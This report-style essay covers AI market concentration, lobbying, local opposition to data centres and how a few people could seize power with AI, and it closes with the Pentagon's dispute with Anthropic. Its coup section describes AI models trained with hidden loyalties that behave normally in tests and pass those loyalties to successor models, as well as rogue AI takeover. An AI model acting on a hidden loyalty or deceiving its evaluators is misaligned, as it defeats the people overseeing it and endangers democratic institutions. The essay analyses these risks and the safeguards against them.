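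Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The company's securities filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

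*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares sold at $83 each and closed at $97.17 on November 19, their first day of trading. The offering raised about an eleventh of what one company had promised to spend. Few newcomers seem likely to raise money on that scale.

If one of these companies got into trouble, the damage would probably spread to its suppliers, investors and lenders. Herbst cites a November 2026 Federal Reserve report that put the largest American banks' exposure to big technology companies, data centre developers, private lenders and utilities at close to $1 trillion.

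### The case that AI entrenches large companies

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute makes the main case that AI strengthens companies that were already too strong. Its account starts around 2012, when researchers found that they could greatly improve existing methods by using more data and computing power. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had plenty of both, hired many leading researchers and became dominant at the field's main conferences. Research increasingly favoured the kind of AI that only rich companies could build.

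On this account, the start-ups that seemed likely to disrupt the industry ended up depending on its large companies. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. The large companies also control the products through which people encounter AI. Google, for instance, added AI features to the office software that businesses already used and raised the price. AI Now thinks the cloud companies will benefit even if AI disappoints, because they will still own the data centres.

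Besides its concerns about markets, AI Now argues that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us": employers, landlords and agencies use it to judge people who often don't know about it and can't contest the result. That would concentrate power in the sense relevant to this report even if many companies sold the software.

The claims about chips and computing hold up well. So does the observation that the leading developers don't change much, since all three companies in front at the end of 2026 were on AI Now's list in 2025. But AI Now also wrote that AI had no profitable uses and that none were "even on the horizon". About a year later, Anthropic made an operating profit for a quarter. This is awkward for AI Now's description of the industry's power as "vastly inflated" and open to disruption, because a company with real customers is harder to disrupt than a bubble. It is also awkward for the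 argument that AI would entrench the dominant companies, because Anthropic, founded only in 2021, has become a serious competitor to them.

Vertesi and colleagues argue more broadly that studying whether a particular AI system is safe or biased can distract people from the network of money and influence behind it. They call these distractions "decoys" and include much criticism of the industry among them. The argument has some merit, since new models get much more attention than computing contracts. But it is difficult to test a theory in which the industry benefits from both its critics and its supporters, and it would be a mistake to conclude that safety rules don't matter.

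### Reasons to expect competition

The leading developer changes often. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 50% of business spending on models in 2023 and Anthropic had 12%. Two years later, Anthropic was ahead. The best model changes even faster. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed an OpenAI model to take the top score on Epoch AI's combined index of tests. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

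A change of leader doesn't always make a market less concentrated, though. In 2023 the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone contributed 2,693 to the index, so the market was already highly concentrated. It remained so after Anthropic overtook OpenAI, because the same few companies had swapped places. Customers still gain from such changes, because each company has to keep improving its models to keep its customers.

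Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents by October 2024. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. A monopolist would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving. However, the best models cost a good deal more, and newer ones often use far more tokens on each task, so a customer's total bill can rise while the price per token falls.

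Open-weight models also limit what the leading companies can charge. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. If a company raised its prices too far, many customers could switch to a free model that was nearly as good.

Some American companies have already switched to Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the models' growing use in American business, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among their examples. Companies were choosing the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to keep the models out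 of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

The chairs were trying to raise an alarm and had reason to choose striking examples, so their report is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But it does show well-known companies treating Chinese models as real substitutes for American ones. If Congress followed the chairs' advice when no good American open model was available, it would remove one of the main limits on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge. The two fears in this dispute conflict here because Chinese competition helps keep American companies from becoming too powerful.

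Models that anyone can download may be only a weak check on concentration. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year when such models were only some months behind the leading ones, so many customers evidently think the lead is worth paying for. That makes sense if they use AI for difficult work, since a model that finishes a job nine times out of ten may be worth far more than one that finishes it six times out of ten.

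### Does cheap access spread power?

Cheap models clearly spread the use of AI. Whether they also spread control over decisions is less obvious.

A tenants' association in a city where one company owns thousands of flats could use a cheap AI model to read leases, find illegal charges and draft complaints, work that used to require a lawyer. The company would have to answer those complaints, so the tenants would gain some power over it. But the company could use the same model to set rents, screen applicants and answer every complaint within minutes. If AI helps the company more than it helps the tenants, the tenants could end up with less power than before, even though both pay the same price for the model.

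The model's developer has a different kind of power over both of them, because it can change the price, withdraw the model or decide which legal questions the model will answer. An open-weight model would free the tenants from that control, but they would still need a developer to release the next one. They would also need chips to run it on, and the chip market is the most concentrated of all.

Cheap access to AI probably spreads some power, mainly to people who used to lack expert help, and it limits how badly a supplier can treat its customers. It does much less to give customers a say in what developers build next.

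### How market power becomes political power

Market power can lead to political power through private wealth. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had $432 billion between them. Herbst took the comparison from a chart by the financier Steven Rattner. The shares fell 8.5% the next day, leaving the stakes worth less than the households' wealth, though the two sums were still close. Wealth doesn't by itself give people power over others, but it lets them pay for campaigns, research institutes and newspapers.

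Companies can also lobby. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent around $6.5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company.

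These are small sums by Washington's standards. All federal lobbying came to $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. If total spending continued at that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 0.2% of it in the first half of 2026. But disclosed spending leaves out much of the companies' influence. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, where Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sat on either side of Trump, and Amodei sat next to President Emmanuel Macron of France. No lobbying firm could have secured those seats, because governments wanted these people there for what their companies make.

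Elections are a harder test of AI companies' influence, because voters can reject the candidates they support. AI money reached the 2026 midterms mostly through *super PACs*, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), which is about what Nvidia takes in every hour and a half.

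Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

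Both networks followed a method that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. They raised a huge fund to spend against a few opponents and deter other politicians from opposing the donors. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

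After that, the networks grew more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In their largest such race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races also lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

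Groups like these can make their results look better than they are by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. The crypto network Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The midterms are decent evidence that AI companies can't simply buy elections, at least when voters are paying attention and both sides have money. They are weaker evidence that the money had no effect. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost even if AI companies had spent nothing. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might also decide to leave AI bills to others, and nobody would count that as a victory for Leading the Future.

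Governments can also come to depend on their suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. With four suppliers, officials can threaten to take their business elsewhere, so the dependence is mild. They can't make that threat to TSMC, and it would carry little weight with Nvidia. But the companies depend on governments too. Nvidia needs a licence to sell its better chips in China, and every company needs permits and electricity for its data centres.

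### Local opposition to data centres

Ordinary citizens have had the most success against the industry by contesting permits. Most data centres need approval from a town or county, so people who have no influence over a frontier model can attend a zoning meeting. According to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026), 833 groups in 49 states were opposing data centres by June 2026, about double the earlier count.

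Several organisations track the results, but they count different things. The first quarter's figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second quarter's come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), which reports on the same project. Heatmap and the firm Relae each have an estimate for the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's estimate.

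| Period in 2026 | What was counted | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July to September | Cancelled after local opposition | Not given | About $130 billion | Heatmap |
| July to September | Stopped by community pushback | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

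These rows can't be added together, because a project that stalled in March may have gone ahead in June or been canceled in August. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae counted seven in total in the same quarter of 2025. Heatmap's estimate for the quarter is twice as high, and Heatmap thinks it is still too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost.

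Heatmap counted at least $260 billion in cancelled projects in the year to the end of September. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists roughly $3 trillion in American data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, so the cancellations equal about 9% of that total. The comparison is rough, and some of the cancelled projects might never have been built anyway, because developers often propose more sites than they mean to use. The opposition has slowed the boom in some places but has not come close to stopping it.

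In November, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Herbst says the exception was Harwood, North Dakota. The country as a whole is probably less hostile than these results suggest, because the measures were in places where people already cared enough to force a vote. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters were worried about electricity bills, local control and the speed of construction. Few of those worries concern superintelligence or who controls it.

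State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for statewide moratoriums appeared in 14 states, with support from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. By September, some state and local governments were adopting restrictions before any developer had applied to build, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Senator-elect James Talarico has called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion.

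This is democratic control, since citizens objected and officials reversed decisions, but it is control only over buildings. A county that refuses a data centre keeps its land and water, but the developer may then build in the next county and train the same model. Widespread refusals could even help the largest companies, which already own data centres. If new ones became very hard to build, the existing ones would be worth more, and start-ups would have to rent from the companies they hoped to challenge.

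## How a few people could come to rule with AI

Ordinary people have power over their rulers because rulers need their cooperation, much as a county has some power over a data centre developer who needs its permission to build. On the night of December 3, 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which he could not empty by himself. A commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out, and that he had not passed on the order. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted to end martial law.

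Rulers also need officials to carry out their decisions, workers to keep the economy going and taxpayers to fund the government. Any of these people can refuse, so rulers who know this avoid orders that too many would disobey. Most arguments that AI could let a few people rule start from the possibility that AI could do all the work rulers now need other people to do. A president with robot soldiers and software officials would have much less reason to consider what human soldiers and officials would accept.

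*Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best move depends on what the others do. An officer may go to prison for joining a coup that fails or opposing one that succeeds, so each officer tries to guess which side the rest will take. According to the essay, autocrats guard against coups by balancing armed forces against each other. Democracies rely more on the legitimacy of elected governments, vetoes spread among several bodies, and professional norms. These democratic defences assume that a plotter has to win over many people, but AI agents trained to obey one person would not need winning over.

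Power is still spread fairly widely compared with what these writers fear. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts more than two billion people in electoral democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

### What oil states can teach

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses these states as an existing example of how AI might make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government that barely taxes its people has less reason to consult them, and they have less reason to demand to know how it spends its money. Oil money can also buy the loyalty of generals and rich families. By contrast, a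 government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

The United States government depends heavily on its citizens' work. In 2024 more than 80% of federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If AI did most of the work, the government would have to raise much of that money from the owners of AI instead.

The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks, though. Norway had been a settled democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The Gulf monarchies also predate their oil money. Oil may therefore do more to preserve a country's existing form of government than to turn democracies into dictatorships.

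Rich democracies also rarely fall. The LessWrong essay cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's observation that no democracy had ever fallen with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, roughly $14,000 in today's money. Turkey may now be an exception, according to the essay. The United States is several times richer than that threshold. But nearly all the countries in Przeworski's record became rich through their citizens' work, so their survival is only modest evidence that democracy would survive in a country that no longer needs that work.

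In one respect the comparison may understate the danger. An oil-rich king still needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, and AI might replace those people too. Another difference is that AI profits would go first to companies, whereas oil revenue often goes straight to the state. A government that relied on taxes from three or four companies might worry more about pleasing them than pleasing voters.

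### Three risk factors for a coup

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how someone might deliberately use AI to seize power. The paper, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy, and identifies three things that would make this easier.

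One way a few people could come to rule is through a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. A soldier or civil servant today may obey the president in almost everything and still refuse to arrest a judge. If the president replaced those people with systems designed to follow the president's orders, nobody would be left to refuse. This could happen openly. Officials might buy the systems to save money, and give the person at the top final control because the chain of command already works that way.

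Another way is to give an AI model a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. A government might then use the model in its army and ministries, believing it was loyal to the state. The danger grows if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on. It also grows if many agencies use the same model, because one act of sabotage would affect them all.

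A few people in a company or government could gain power by keeping the strongest AI model to themselves and using it to plan, persuade, hack computers or design weapons. Other people would have no comparable system to defend themselves with, and might not even know the model existed.

Heads of government are best placed to demand openly loyal AI workers, while developers are best placed to hide a loyalty in a model. If they worked together, they would have less need to do either, because the company would supply the capability and the government the authority to use it.

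The paper proposes safeguards meant to make other people's agreement necessary again. Companies and governments would adopt rules against using AI to seize power and train models to follow them. Auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and developers would protect the training process from their own staff as well as from outsiders. Several independent bodies would have access to the strongest systems, and governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. The LessWrong essay adds that important actions should need approval from several people.

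Davidson described further safeguards in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. AI systems would follow the law and company rules instead of the personal commands of a chief executive or president, and would report suspicious activity to several powerful people. A separate program would watch for harmful activity and shut it down.

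Many of these measures take little effort relative to the danger. A company that already protects its models from foreign spies could require two senior people to approve any change to a model's instructions about whom to obey. But the measures' effectiveness depends on who carries them out. A report of suspicious activity is no help if everyone who receives it is part of the plot, and a president might appoint the auditors. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders installing their allies to supervise AI labs and calling this protection against a coup. Leaders would find it harder to do this with auditors who answered to a court or to a legislature with opposition members.

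Hadshar thinks that a few people could gain this much power without a coup. She told 80,000 Hours that the process includes shaping what people know and what they believe in, until a handful of people control the political decisions that matter. Qureshi, who interviewed her, concludes that the main political question may become whether elections still matter, rather than who wins them.

### Losing power when nobody plots

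Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose power even though nobody is trying to take it from them. Companies, governments and individuals each adopt AI because it is useful, and together they gradually make people unnecessary. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and his co-authors start from the premise that economies and states serve people for two reasons. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which they consider more important, is that economies and states can't run without people. This second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in an economy or a state that could do without people.

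Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people earn money by doing something useful and spend it on things they want, so businesses have good reason to make those things. If AI could do the same work for less, a company that kept people in charge would lose customers to one that didn't. Employers would stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take over, and students would stop preparing for them, which would speed up the replacement.

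People might not get much warning from wages. In a simplified model in the paper, adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Several years of good pay would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, songs, religions and political ideas have needed people to repeat them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for each other, a destructive idea could keep spreading after it had harmed the people who believed it. This is the most speculative part of the theory. People already share many harmful ideas without AI, and it is hard to tell how much worse AI would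 make this.

The first effects in government could be pleasant. AI officials might answer letters overnight and never take bribes. Legislators might ask an AI system to draft a bill, then to predict its effects, and finally to explain what the existing law means. Elections would continue, but elected officials would make fewer and fewer decisions themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they can lose influence over the other two as a result, even though the three might be expected to correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. Suppose companies replace half of a country's office workers with AI. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI, who spend some of it on lobbying and advertising against limits on replacement. (The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and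 public attitudes.) The resulting laws make it easier to replace the remaining workers.

The government then taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them. If voters also ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, officials gain influence over what those voters see and hear. A government with that influence, control of everyone's income, and AI that could predict and stop protests would risk little by ignoring public opinion.

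Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. They suggest that this could end in human extinction, though that would require many more things to go wrong than a loss of influence.

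Each step in this process is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly one leads to the next, and some could work in the opposite direction. If half the office workers in a country lost their jobs, they would be a formidable bloc of voters in the years just afterward. They could demand shares in AI companies instead of benefits that a later government could cut. The outcome depends on whether people use their remaining power before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about that, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. But they suggest ways to detect it, such as tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

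Even the people who owned the AI companies at the start could lose influence if their systems worked too fast for anyone to supervise, so the result might not be rule by a few people. In *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, another LessWrong post, the author also doubts that the first people to hold concentrated influence over AI would necessarily keep it, partly because a frontier company would be an attractive target for takeover by a rogue AI.

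### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk at about 11.5%, plus any risk that remains if either is false.

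The 23% mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges around the figures are wide, as nonplus acknowledges. Such a model can help someone think consistently, but it can't make the inputs more accurate, and small differences in them can change the result a lot. If a plot needs five things to go right, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plot has about an 8% chance of success. If each has an 80% chance, that rises to 33%.

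Other people's guesses differ widely. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives more than a 50% chance that current trends lead by default to stable autocracy. In a simulation by the same author, the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because an autocracy could have thousands of people near the top. Neither rests on a record of similar events, so policy shouldn't depend on the difference between 15% and 23%.

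nonplus's estimate is more useful for its reasoning about who might take power than for its total. Heads of government account for more than half of the risk. The two routes that contribute the most are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy working with a top AI company to take control. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total, because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

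In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a situation in which that explanation would fail. One company's AI becomes so much better than the rest that the police and the army have to rely on it. If the AI put the company's orders above the government's, the state would in effect have foreign double agents throughout its ranks. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. One reader replied that the government would probably take control of the companies before then, which would create its own problems of concentrated power. That reply is closer to nonplus's view, and a government takeover seems more likely than Cotra's scenario as long as officials notice what is happening while they can still act without the company's help.

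### Could rivals, institutions or the AI itself prevent it?

No company currently has exclusive access to the best AI for long. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. A company that tried to misuse its best model would face others with models nearly as good. She doubts that the companies would stay this close through an intelligence explosion, when even a few months' lead could become enormous.

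Even if no company pulled far ahead, competition among them would protect people from only some of these dangers. A president who wanted obedient AI officials could buy them from all three. Competition also wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, and could speed it up, because competition pushes companies to replace people with AI.

Courts, legislatures and voters might also resist, as they often have before. In the 2026 midterms, American voters defeated candidates backed by AI money. Hadshar, quoted by Qureshi, answers that these checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed and against human abilities. South Korea's legislators had time to reach parliament, and some climbed its fence to get in. They might not have had that chance if software had identified every likely opponent and locked the doors before the president spoke.

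The institutions could use AI too. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful possibility in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their past statements. This used to take time and expertise, so cheap AI could help the public more than it helps politicians. AI would help the public much less if the government had far better AI than its citizens or no longer needed their votes.

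An AI system might refuse to take part in a coup. If every copy of a model refused, the model could be a better safeguard than human soldiers, some of whom usually go along. Cotra wants the law to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. She also wants internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise.

An AI can be trained to refuse to help with a coup, but whoever controls the training can remove that refusal, and that person may be the one planning the coup. It can also be unclear whether an order is legal when it is given. A president may declare an emergency under a real statute, and the courts may take weeks to decide whether the declaration was valid. An AI that carried out the order in the meantime could help end a democracy. But refusing could stop a legitimate response to an invasion, and the AI would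 be overruling an elected leader, a power nobody voted to give it. A safer design might carry out ordinary emergency work but refuse to arrest legislators, judges or journalists until a court had ruled.

The predictions about AI's abilities may also be wrong. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" among the things that could follow the creation of AGI. In that case, progress meets bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, the effects arrive slowly, and governments cope. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that those scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped at systems that still needed skilled people to supervise them, those people would keep some of their power to refuse.

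Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that it would be much harder for rogue AI to seize military power and overthrow governments by force than many people in AI safety suggest. The argument would also apply fairly well to a company leader who had clever software but no army, but less well to a president, who already commands an army and only needs to keep it from refusing orders.

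Each of these arguments about capability could prove partly right. A dictator could benefit from AI that let a police force work with half as many officers, even if it never replaced the rest. The danger would be smaller than the one Davidson and his co-authors describe, but it could arrive much sooner.

### Does racing make it more likely?

Guarding against one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate can make the other more likely. An autocracy may overtake the democracies if they slow down, but hurrying gives a democratic head of government more reason to join forces with the leading company, keep its best model secret and put AI into the army before anyone has checked it for hidden loyalties. Kulveit and colleagues also list competition between states among the pressures to replace human soldiers and officials.

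The reader who imagined leaders installing their allies in AI labs also suggested that leaders who feared a coup with AI might speed up the race with China. Each side might want to ensure that anyone who seized power this way was one of their own.

How much racing adds to the risk depends on what a government gives up to go faster. Limits on chip sales can help a country stay ahead without giving its president any more control over AI at home. Skipping audits might save a few weeks, but it would remove one of the few ways of finding out whether an AI is secretly loyal to someone. A democracy can worry about an autocracy overtaking it and still have good reason to keep the audits. The choice would be harder if the two were only weeks apart and one was about to gain a decisive advantage.

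### One central project or several?

Some people want to merge the leading American efforts into one project under government control, as Aschenbrenner proposed. This could make development safer. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, teams usually take less care as their number grows, and a team with no rivals would have no reason to hurry. Guards could protect one site from spies more easily than five. A legislature might also find one project easier to supervise, especially if the legislature controlled the project's budget.

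Centralisation would also put the strongest AI under one chain of command. A government that wanted to prevent exclusive access would instead create it by law. A hidden loyalty in the project's model could reach every agency, and no independent supplier would have a comparable model to help uncover it. If the project was secret, few legislators would know enough to object. Centralisation might also provoke China into starting a similar project, which would bring back the pressure to hurry that merging was supposed to end.

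Whether several AI projects are safer than one depends on how often rivals can stop a leader from seizing power. Suppose the head of any project has a 10% chance of trying, and would succeed unless a rival project intervened. With one project, the risk of a takeover is 10%. With four, there is a 34% chance that at least one leader tries. If rivals stop nine attempts out of ten, the risk of a takeover falls to about 4%, but if they stop only half, it rises to about 19%. Four projects are safer than one only if rivals stop at least roughly three attempts out of four.

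Rivals could stop that many only if they stayed close in ability and knew what the others were doing. Cotra thinks it would be hard to keep several companies level, and that trying would leave each less time for safety. She proposes instead requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. The police, the courts and competing companies could then use the same AI as its maker, even if no rival could build one as good.

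Under the rule, criminals could also buy a model that was good at hacking, and a rich company could still run far more copies than a court could afford. A company might secretly keep a better model for itself, and an outside inspector would need access to its data centres and training records to find out.

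## Who controls the leading companies

Most proposals for restraining AI companies give the job to a government, which must itself be restrained. In 2026 the Trump administration used its power against Anthropic twice. It barred the company from military work after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, and it later issued an order that took the company's two strongest models off the market for 18 days. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down, partly by choice and partly under new laws. In each case it matters who made the decision, which law gave them the power, who could reverse it and who got a hearing.

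### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed uses that ordinary customers' terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude and couldn't change or shut down a model already in use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

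In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address".

Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

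Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He allowed agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which, taken literally, barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

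Hegseth then formalized the designation under two procurement laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and challenges under it can go only to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

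The California court sided with Anthropic, provisionally in March and in a final ruling on August 27. The judge found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael had written after both posts. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had secret access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

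The judge concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a proper hearing, and gone well beyond the 2010 law. That law doesn't let the secretary cut a company off from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business. But the judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the 2018 act, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who accepted for the majority that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and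 the military would need new versions, so the company could limit what Claude did even without a remote off switch.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists manipulation alongside sabotage, and she thought Congress used "manipulation" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

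The two rulings apply different laws, so both can stand. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is unlawful. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, complaining of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

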